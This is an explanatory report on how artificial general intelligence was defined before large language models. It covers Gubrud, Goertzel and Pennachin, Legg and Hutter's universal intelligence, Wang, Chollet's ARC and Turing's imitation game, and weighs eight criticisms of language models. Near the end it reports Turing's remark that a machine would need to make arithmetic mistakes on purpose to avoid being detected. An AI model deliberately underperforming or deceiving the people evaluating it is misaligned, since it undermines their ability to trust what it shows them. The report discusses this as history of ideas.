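# How artificial general intelligence was defined before large language models, and whether those definitions anticipated today's disputes

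## Where does the term AGI come from, and what is disputed about language models?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of machine whose intelligence is not limited to one task. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. Beyond that contrast, writers differ on what the term requires. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, defines AGI by the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and carry knowledge from one setting to another. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that claims of AGI are increasingly common and asks whether anyone can agree on what it is.

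Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products. Critics say that these models lack abilities that a general intelligence must have. Defenders often reply that the critics came up with those requirements only after the models had met the older standards. That claim can be checked against what people wrote about general machine intelligence before LLMs existed.

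### The aim of 1955 and the turn to narrow AI

Researchers wanted to build a general machine long before the term AGI existed. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Under a separate heading on self-improvement, they wrote that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself. Under the heading on language, they speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules.

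By the 1970s the work had run into trouble. According to American Heritage, nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Researchers narrowed their goals to vision, robots that moved responsively, or "expert systems", programs that worked with information from one field, such as medical diagnosis. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last updated February 2026), dates this shift to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. The narrow programs could be very good at their tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

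### Gubrud's definition of 1997

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He was mainly worried about molecular-scale factories that could copy themselves. A country with such factories could multiply its arsenal within days, so in a confrontation between equals each side would feel pressed to strike first. Gubrud thought that sufficiently advanced AI would create much the same danger even without the factories, because it would remove people from military production. He therefore defined the sort of AI he meant, in one long sentence followed by some qualifications.

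The first clause requires systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which is a condition on their machinery rather than their behaviour. Gubrud relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated from trends in computing power that computers would match brains at equal cost within a few decades. Gubrud gave no unit of complexity, so the clause cannot be used to decide whether a particular system qualifies. He also immediately loosened the condition by adding that the systems need not be modelled on the brain.

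The systems must also "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". The word "acquire" matters most for today's disputes, and Gubrud did not say when a system should acquire its knowledge. A machine that learned everything during one long period of training would satisfy his wording, and so would one that kept learning every day. If anything, he leaned towards the first, since he counted it as an advantage that such a machine could be copied "without a 20-year educational process".

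The third clause is the most important. It requires that the systems be able to replace a thinking person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that calls for one. Gubrud's examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The standard is whether the machine can take over the job, and meeting it requires many abilities that the clause doesn't mention. Running a mine, for example, requires remembering where the water came in last spring and acting differently this spring. The clause therefore implies lasting memory, although Gubrud never wrote that an AGI must have it.

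He wrote that the systems "do not have to be 'conscious'" (the inner quotation marks are his) or have any other competence that their application does not strictly need. His definition also does not require them to have goals of their own. He was alarmed by the prospect of an obedient automated war machine, one that "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". He also expected real AI systems to be only roughly like people and to bypass human equivalence as they developed, which fits awkwardly with any definition that waits for a machine to match humans across the board.

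### A title for a book

Gubrud used the term in passing, and the people who popularized it did not know of him. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel explained that "Real AI" had been too edgy, "since after all, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He thought the new term lacked pizazz but accepted it as the best available.

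Peter Voss, who wrote one of the chapters, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together after trying various ideas. The two accounts are compatible if Legg made the suggestion and the others agreed, though each man describes his own part somewhat differently. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, and now says he spread the term but did not coin it.

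The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly the same goal, but Goertzel objected to that name for two reasons. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to a program like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" to name a thesis he wanted to attack, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. A machine could do every job on Gubrud's list even if that thesis were false, so the two senses are distinct. "General intelligence" recalled the g factor, psychologists' term for the common element in people's performance on different mental tests. Goertzel still thought all three words of the new term were flawed, and he objected to "general" because no real system will ever be totally general.

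*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) has a copyright date of 2007, though Goertzel recalls it coming out in 2005 and Wang in 2006. It opens with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth four, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel and Pennachin did not think that combining such specialists would produce general intelligence. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

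They defined AGI "loosely speaking". An AGI has autonomous self-control and a reasonable degree of self-understanding, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it "didn't know about" when its makers created it. A few pages later in their introductory chapter, they described the goal less soberly, as a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

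This definition differs in kind from Gubrud's. He described a replacement for workers and officers, whatever went on inside it, while Goertzel and Pennachin described an autonomous mind and set no level of performance. They rejected the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they saw no way to apply it to systems unlike humans. Their second version includes worries and feelings, which conflicts directly with Gubrud's exclusion of everything irrelevant to the job. They also required an AGI to be able to learn after its creation, which Gubrud had left open, but they did not say that it must retain what it learns. The General Problem Solver, an early program, solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi by breaking a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with them. Goertzel and Pennachin took learning seriously enough to deny that these puzzles were really general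 problems, because "there is no learning involved".

In 2006 about 40 researchers met for the first workshop under the name AGI. Regular conferences followed from 2008 and a journal in 2009. By Wang's account, the participants did not agree on a definition, but they shared the view that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, and many of them regarded AGI as simply the original AI with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on narrow AI. In a later book chapter, *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence in this sense as a general-purpose capability that includes generalising broadly "to fundamentally new areas".

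Even the "G" had several readings. Opponents took it to mean a machine that can solve all problems, which Wang says no AGI researcher had proposed; he and Goertzel had written in 2007 that they meant "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Others mean all problems that humans can solve, or all problems that any computer could solve. Wang's own system, NARS, follows a fourth reading, in which a general machine can try to solve any problem that one can represent to it. Wang traces many of the current debates over language models to the reading based on problems humans can solve. He has a stake in this claim because his own system follows a different reading, but the point holds up. A model that passes examinations in law and chemistry will impress someone who measures generality by the range of human problems solved, while someone who measures it by what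 a system can come to do with experience will ask what the model learned from taking them.

### What a language model is, and what critics say it lacks

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network estimate, at each position, the probability of every possible next token. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next; it is zero if *p* was 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of tokens the network predicts well, and it has learned a good deal of grammar, facts and methods of calculation because they all help prediction. In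 further training, people write sample answers or rate the network's own, or a program checks its solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters towards answers that score well. The developer then usually freezes the parameters and releases the model. In use, the model takes in a text, such as a question with documents attached, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can apply a rule or a new word that it meets in that text, which is called in-context learning, but its parameters don't change, and nothing carries over once the text is gone. Many products therefore save notes and feed them back in later, or connect the model to search engines and other software.

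Critics attribute eight shortcomings to systems of this kind. All eight are in dispute, and in the critics' terms they are these:

1. **No lasting learning after training.** A model gains no durable knowledge or skill from its use, because its parameters no longer change.
2. **Weak long-term memory.** It has no dependable record of what it did and met over weeks or months.
3. **No grounding in perception and action.** Its words connect to other words, and not through senses and deeds to the things they stand for.
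4. **No self-directed goals.** It acts when someone prompts it, towards ends that someone else has chosen.
5. **Need for vast training data.** It requires far more text to learn a language than any child hears.
6. **Failure on unfamiliar or recombined problems.** It does badly when a problem differs from its training examples, or puts familiar parts together in a new way.
7. **Missing causal models and common sense.** It can repeat what people say about the world without a working model of what causes what.
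8. **Confident false statements and poor knowledge of its own limits.** It asserts things that are untrue and often cannot tell what it does not know.

Some of these objections are similar but distinct. A system might keep a perfect record of events, which would answer the second objection, but never get better at anything, so the first would still apply. Defenders respond in two ways. Sometimes they dispute the facts, arguing that a model that receives images and operates a computer or a robot has some perception and some action, whatever was true of text-only models. At other times they accept the facts but deny that they matter. They argue that a person who can't form new memories may still be intelligent, and that comparing a model's training data with a child's may be unfair to the model because the child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Better experiments can help with the first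 kind of dispute. The second is about what "general intelligence" should mean, so the older definitions are directly relevant to it.

Wang observes that when people say an AGI system has some capability, they have often seen only one instance of it, not proficiency in most cases. Critics can make the opposite mistake by taking one absurd answer as proof that a system lacks an ability altogether.

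### What would count as foresight

May 2020 is a reasonable cutoff for pre-LLM texts. In that month OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could carry out many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. A cutoff is needed to judge foresight, because anyone who wrote about AGI after seeing a language model could have observed its faults directly. OpenAI had already released the first GPT in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019, and a well-informed author in 2019 may have had them in mind. This report therefore treats texts from mid-2018 to May 2020 as transitional and gives a warning in one of them less weight than the same warning from 2007.

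The older texts also mix definitions, tests and requirements. A definition, such as Gubrud's, says what AGI is. A test is a task proposed as evidence of general intelligence in any machine that completes it. One example is the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American notes that this test is often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A requirement is a single ability or property that a writer says an AGI must have, such as learning to solve problems that were unknown when it was created.

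The distinction matters because a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". This is a list of feats. Greasing a car requires a body, and so perception and action, but Minsky did not say there that reading Shakespeare depends on having handled cars, which is roughly what the critics' third charge asserts. In a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) pointed out a further weakness of tests. It may be fairly easy to say what would show that human-level AGI has arrived, such as a robot graduating from a university, but it is much harder to agree on how to measure partial progress.

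This report calls each of the eight shortcomings *named* if a pre-LLM writer required the ability that critics now find missing. It is *diagnosed* if the writer also said what kind of system would lack that ability and why, and *absent* if the writer did not mention it. Gubrud's 1997 definition names the acquisition of knowledge but leaves open whether learning must continue during use. Self-directed goals, the fourth shortcoming, are absent from it, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book names something close to them, "autonomous self-control". Of the two earliest definitions of AGI, therefore, only the second supports critics who say that a machine without its own goals cannot be an AGI.

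Almost everyone who has written about intelligent machines says that they must learn, and the Dartmouth proposal included learning in its founding conjecture. Naming an ability like this is little evidence that a writer foresaw later problems, because someone with no idea how future systems might fail would have named it too. It also doesn't settle the present dispute. Language models learn during training and, in a more limited way, from the text they are given, so a defender can cite "must learn" as a standard they meet.

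Voss's chapter in the 2007 book makes two kinds of statement about learning, a few pages apart. The first is a general requirement that an AGI's learning be autonomous and adaptive. The second is an observation that systems which learn in batches are in many cases "unable to adapt beyond the initial training set without reprogramming or retraining". The requirement is part of a definition, so no evidence could prove it false. The observation is a testable claim that a particular way of training systems leaves them unable to add to what they know, and it would be wrong if systems trained that way adapted well to changed conditions. Voss was describing the AI of his own day, and his diagnosis may not fit later systems. It applies to a language model only so far as the model shares the feature he blamed, and in-context learning is the obvious ground for disputing that it does.

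## How did researchers define general intelligence formally?

Gubrud and the editors of the 2007 book wrote their definitions in ordinary words, and nobody could use them to work out which of two machines was more intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had suggested the book's title, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter published a definition meant to settle such questions by calculation. Pei Wang had proposed a one-sentence definition in 1995, which he defended in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A few months later François Chollet, then at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). These researchers disagreed mainly about resources. Legg and Hutter counted only results, Wang made scarce resources part of his definition of intelligence, and Chollet divided results by the knowledge and data that went into them.

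### Success across all computable environments

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. Some conflict over whether knowledge already acquired is part of intelligence, which matters for language models. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon wrote in 1921 that intelligence is "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". For H. Woodrow it was "the capacity to acquire capacity", and for the AI researcher Roger Schank it meant "getting better over time". A model with enormous knowledge and fixed parameters does well by the "knowledge possessed" half of Henmon's definition but badly by Schank's, because its parameters don't change with experience.

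Legg and Hutter found that most of the definitions described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at a goal, and adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence does not mention learning, which they considered implicit because an agent that can't learn will fail in many environments.

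To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter modeled an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for a correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The reward replaces instructions because dogs and some possible machines can't understand a task explained in words.

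The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, again from the whole history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
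- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter called the agent's universal intelligence.

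E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but the examiner would mark 58 wrong. An intelligent agent should on average do better by preferring the simple answer, and the weights are meant to ensure that it does.

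No program can compute K. Proving that an environment has no shorter description requires knowing what every shorter program eventually produces, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but said they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has no hidden pattern. No real computer can run the agent with the highest possible score either, which Hutter had earlier called AIXI, because it considers every environment that might have produced its history, gives each its proper weight, and picks the action with the best expected reward.

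### The trouble with the reference machine

An invented example with three environments shows how the sum behaves and where it is vulnerable. A specialist scores 1 in environment A and 0 in the other two, while a generalist scores 0.8 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 bits | about 0.031 | 0 | 0.8 |
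| C | 10 bits | about 0.001 | 0 | 0.8 |

The specialist's universal intelligence is 0.25 and the generalist's is about 0.226, so the specialist wins even though it is helpless in two of the three environments. Suppose a different reference machine has a built-in command that makes B easy to describe, while A needs a longer program, which swaps the complexities of A and B. For the same two agents, the specialist's score falls to about 0.031, while the generalist, which does equally well in every environment, stays at about 0.226 and now wins.

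Legg and Hutter knew of this problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing the reference machine alters K by at most the length of the translator. But K is in an exponent, so in the example a shift of three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight. Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of two agents can change, and suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, which they expected would make the effect minor for highly intelligent agents. They also expected specialists to score poorly on their measure. Deep Blue, for example, would score very low because chess takes many bits to describe and the program earns almost no reward in other environments.

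At the 2009 AGI conference, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proved that an unrestricted choice of reference machine can be much worse than a swap. His paper *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* shows how to build a machine that favours any chosen environment. The one-digit program "1" produces that environment, and every other environment needs a program that begins with a long row of zeros. The favoured environment then has half of all the possible weight. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is chess, a program that plays perfectly and can do nothing else scores about 0.5, while an agent that scores 0.8 in every environment gets about 0.4.

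Hibbard also thought the measure might be wrong to give shorter programs more weight, and he published this objection although his reviewers had discouraged it. He argued that short programs deserve preference as solutions to a problem, but this measure uses programs as the problems, and longer programs pose harder ones. Legg and Hutter had partly answered this in their original paper by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. A complex environment can be very easy, for instance if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link Legg and Hutter made between intelligence and performance in decision making, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for their formula.

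Hibbard himself showed that dropping the preference for simplicity altogether doesn't work either. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future. A useful measure must therefore give more weight to orderly environments. Hibbard proposed basing the measure on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would favour environments that resemble the physical world.

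The most damaging results came from Hutter himself, in a paper with Jan Leike, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). They showed that AIXI can start out expecting that any departure from a certain routine will bring zero reward forever, which they called going to hell. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns that the expectation was false. An AIXI that uses one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when the intelligence measure takes its weights from another. Conversely, any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

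One reply is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agreed that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller had tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable ranking he wanted turned out not to exist. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. A modified agent can approach the best possible average performance whichever machine it starts from, though it may have to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and acts on it for a while. Exploration can improve the agent, but the scale remains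 as subjective as before, so a universal intelligence score is meaningful only if the reference machine is also stated.

Anyone who builds a practical test has to make that choice openly. In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo devised the C-Test, which uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. He graded the sequences by replacing K with a computable quantity that also takes a program's running time into account. The sequence a, d, g, j, with m as the answer, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, followed by g, has 12. Legg and Hutter admired the test but objected that it requires only prediction, not action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) later proposed an "anytime" test with interactive tasks in *Measuring universal intelligence*. The examiner adjusts the difficulty to the subject and can stop at any moment, and a longer session gives a better estimate. Legg and Veness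 (2011) also worked on turning the formula into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### A fixed rule that can learn

Under this definition, a language model can count as a learner even if its parameters never change. The agent π is itself a fixed rule, and what it "learns" is contained in the growing history that it receives. A language model is likewise a fixed rule that turns the text so far into the next output, so its in-context learning counts in full.

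The model's weak point is its limited text input, whereas π receives the whole history, however long. Legg and Hutter illustrated the value of a longer history with very simple agents. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps statistics only on its latest observation misses this pattern, but an agent that also records its last two actions finds it. They noted that lengthening the record further could produce agents with still higher scores. A frozen model fails in the same way whenever success depends on information that has dropped out of its input, unless other software has saved that information and restores it.

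Wide knowledge raises an agent's score only to the extent that it helps the agent earn reward. In reply to Henmon's definition, Legg and Hutter asked whether a library is intelligent, and they required that an agent be able to use its knowledge for some purpose. They did not care how an agent acquired its abilities, and would have accepted an impossibly large table of stored answers if it worked in enough environments. Leike and Hutter later confirmed that this follows from the mathematics, since an agent can come very close to AIXI's score by memorising a long enough list of AIXI's opening moves. The formula takes no account of the trillions of words used to train a language model. It also sets no threshold for AGI, and Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high on it, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

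### Adaptation when knowledge and resources run short

In 1995, Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". The definition is short, and most of its meaning depends on the word "insufficient". In the later article, Wang gave four criteria for a good working definition: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

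Wang's definition restricts the system's design as well as describing its situation. The system must have a fixed amount of processing power and storage. It must work in real time, so that new tasks can arrive at any moment and be due before it has considered everything relevant. It must also be open to new experience of any content, including evidence against its beliefs and questions its designers never thought of. A program that sorts lists isn't intelligent in Wang's sense, however fast it runs, because its designer gave it a complete method, it takes as long as it needs, and it rejects any input that is not a list. AIXI isn't intelligent in this sense either, because it needs unlimited computation.

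Legg and Hutter had already objected to such resource clauses, including Wang's, which they quoted. They argued that if limited resources are unavoidable, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, the clause is wrong, because an extremely powerful machine built on new physics would surely still be intelligent. They added that people wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. The objection works against a definition meant to cover every conceivable mind. It has less force against Wang's, which is meant to guide research, since a design that assumes unlimited computation may offer little help to someone with a finite computer. Wang's online introduction fairly reports that critics call the AIXI approach unrealistic and the approach of his own NARS vague and unintuitive.

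The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's 2019 article. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) considered Wang's abstractions careful and thorough but wanted the definition to give slightly more weight to success at tasks, which they argued would bring it closer to how people speak of intelligence in animals and human experts. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) complained that Wang had promised a definition of AI but delivered only a theory of intelligence in general. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) said the article argued for one definition and one research project, NARS, and called for a broader definition.

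Crosby and Shevlin's proposal to give task success more weight makes the most difference to language models. Under Wang's definition, a system's intelligence depends on what it does when its knowledge is insufficient, not on how much it knows. A frozen model has finite capacity, and anyone can ask it an unexpected question at any time. It can also adapt to new information within a conversation, but on a strict reading its adaptation ends with that conversation. A defender could answer that the adaptive system is the model together with the company that retrains it, though this would make the company's engineers part of the intelligence. If task success counted for more, a model that adapts little but performs well across thousands of subjects would be rated closer to how its users rate it.

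### Skill divided by what went into it

Chollet's paper, from November 2019, belongs to the transitional period. In it, he contrasted two old views of intelligence, as a collection of skills at particular tasks and as a general ability to learn, and sided with the second. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes a later remark in which he distinguished intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, which the process produces.

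He defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a required level of skill:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples do not supply. It is near 0 if the test repeats the training and near 1 if the training barely helps. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it began learning. Experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet's full version also weights tasks by their importance and averages over different courses of training. He measured all these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like K, they cannot be computed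 exactly.

An example with invented numbers shows why skill gained from large amounts of data counts for so little. Two systems reach the same standard at a new game, and both begin with priors of 0.1. One learns from a handful of matches, so its experience is 0.3 and the remaining difficulty is 0.6. It scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The other trains on almost every situation that can occur in the game, so its experience is 0.9 and the remaining difficulty is only 0.05. It scores 0.05 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.05, one-thirtieth of the first system's score. The additional data lowers the score both by increasing experience and by leaving less to generalise. Chollet wrote that unlimited priors or training data let experimenters "buy" any level of skill, which hides how well the system can generalise.

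He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to apply this idea. Each puzzle has usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might show a loose shape and a wall, and the second might show the shape pushed up against the wall. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the answer to a new grid, with every cell correct.

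Chollet designed the puzzles around the parts of his definition. To keep priors equal, the puzzles require only knowledge that he took to be common to all people from early childhood, such as knowing that objects hold together, how to count small numbers, and how simple shapes work. They contain no words and require no other facts about the world. The small number of examples limits the solver's experience. To keep generalisation difficult, he made the puzzles different from one another and withheld 200 of the 1,000 from publication, so that developers could neither train on those 200 nor write a program for each. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the task as identifying abstract relations and applying them to new configurations.

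A benchmark can only partly enforce such a definition, because developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems beat the first version of ARC by scaling up computation, and ARC-AGI-2 was a response. The same paper objects, more fundamentally, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. Both criticisms seem fair, though the one about puzzles applies more to ARC than to Chollet's formula, which leaves the range of tasks open.

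Later work has also changed what "efficiency" refers to. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared efficiency by cost and found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ more than a thousandfold. Chollet's formula, however, measures information rather than money, and he treated efficiency in computing, time and energy as separate matters. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines efficiency as the number of actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar interactive environment on first contact, compared with the number humans need. Actions are easy to count and allow a direct comparison with people, but the score leaves out the system's earlier training, which Chollet's formula would count against it.

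Chollet's formula puts everything a language model learned in training in the denominator, either as priors, if the "system" is the finished model, or as experience, if the system is the untrained network together with its training procedure. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a system could therefore surpass an educated adult in tasks that depend on knowledge and still do very badly at new reasoning. A model with fixed parameters can still acquire a skill efficiently, for example by grasping a new rule from three examples in its input, even if it forgets the rule a minute later. Each ARC puzzle is independent, so remembering the last one doesn't help.

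### The eight shortcomings under each definition

The grades below apply to the definitions and their authors' arguments for them. "Implied" marks an ability that a definition in effect requires, though its author did not say so.

| Shortcoming | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting learning after training | Named, within one environment | Named | Learning named, retention absent |
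| Weak long-term memory | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| No grounding in perception and action | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| No self-directed goals | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Need for vast training data | Absent for data used before the test | Implied | Diagnosed |
| Failure on unfamiliar problems | Diagnosed | Named | Diagnosed |
| Missing causal models and common sense | Absent | Absent | Absent |
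| Confident false statements | Absent | Implied | Absent |

Some of the omissions are deliberate. Legg and Hutter's agent pursues whatever the environment rewards, so its goals always come from outside. They discussed Searle's argument that a machine might handle symbols without understanding them, and answered that understanding matters only if it affects performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise finds that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Wang's definition assumes finite capacity, which is a reason not to demand a complete memory, because a system with limited storage that never stops receiving new experience will have to forget some of it. His definition also implies that a system should be somewhat cautious about its own beliefs, since it never has enough knowledge and can always turn out to be wrong.

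Legg and Hutter used a chess example to diagnose the difficulty machines have with unfamiliar problems. If someone changed the rules, they wrote, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened. Their example was a program built for a single game, so the diagnosis doesn't automatically apply to a network trained on most of what people have written.

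In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter also observed that most intelligence tests are static. They measure what someone knows and how well they solve one-off problems, but not how they improve. A computer might get a respectable IQ score using algorithms for the usual types of question and be "next to useless" at anything else. Legg and Hutter preferred dynamic tests, in which the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and watches whether the subject adapts. Being able to solve a hard problem at once, they wrote, is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". This clearly anticipated Chollet's central complaint about skill gained from data, eleven years before the first GPT. But they did not build the distinction into their formula, so an agent with the answers already stored scores at least as well as one that has to learn them.

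## Which definitions set human performance as the standard?

The formulas of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet are hard to apply because nobody can compute their quantities exactly. Many other writers used human performance as the standard instead. Their definitions and tests depend on whether a machine can hold a conversation, make coffee, earn a degree or do a job, and mostly don't specify how it works inside. Gubrud's 1997 definition, whose examples include running a mine and planning a battle, is largely of this kind.

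### Conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help him. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as he did when both players were human.

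Under this criterion, the machine has to fool the interrogator about as often as men do, so the pass mark depends on how well men play. If men fool him in only 10 games out of 100, the machine needs to fool him only about 10 times. Later in the paper, Turing changed the game so that the machine plays against a man and tries to give the answers a man would naturally give.

The 30% pass mark that people often quote comes from a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He did not write that a machine that played this well would count as intelligent. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge. It reportedly convinced 33% of the judges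 at one event that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed, but many AI researchers were unimpressed.

Turing chose typed conversation because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Questions and answers could also cover almost any field of human activity. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The player declines to write the sonnet, takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100, and finds the checkmate. The arithmetic error may be deliberate, since Turing noted elsewhere that a machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose to avoid giving itself away. He compared the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

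To do well in Turing's imitation game, a machine needs broad knowledge, a sense of what the interrogator expects from a person, and a memory of the conversation so far. It doesn't need to have senses, to learn, or to remember anything afterwards. Turing did think the practical way to build such a machine was to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it. He estimated that writing the adult program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, but the interrogator would judge a machine built either way by the same standard.

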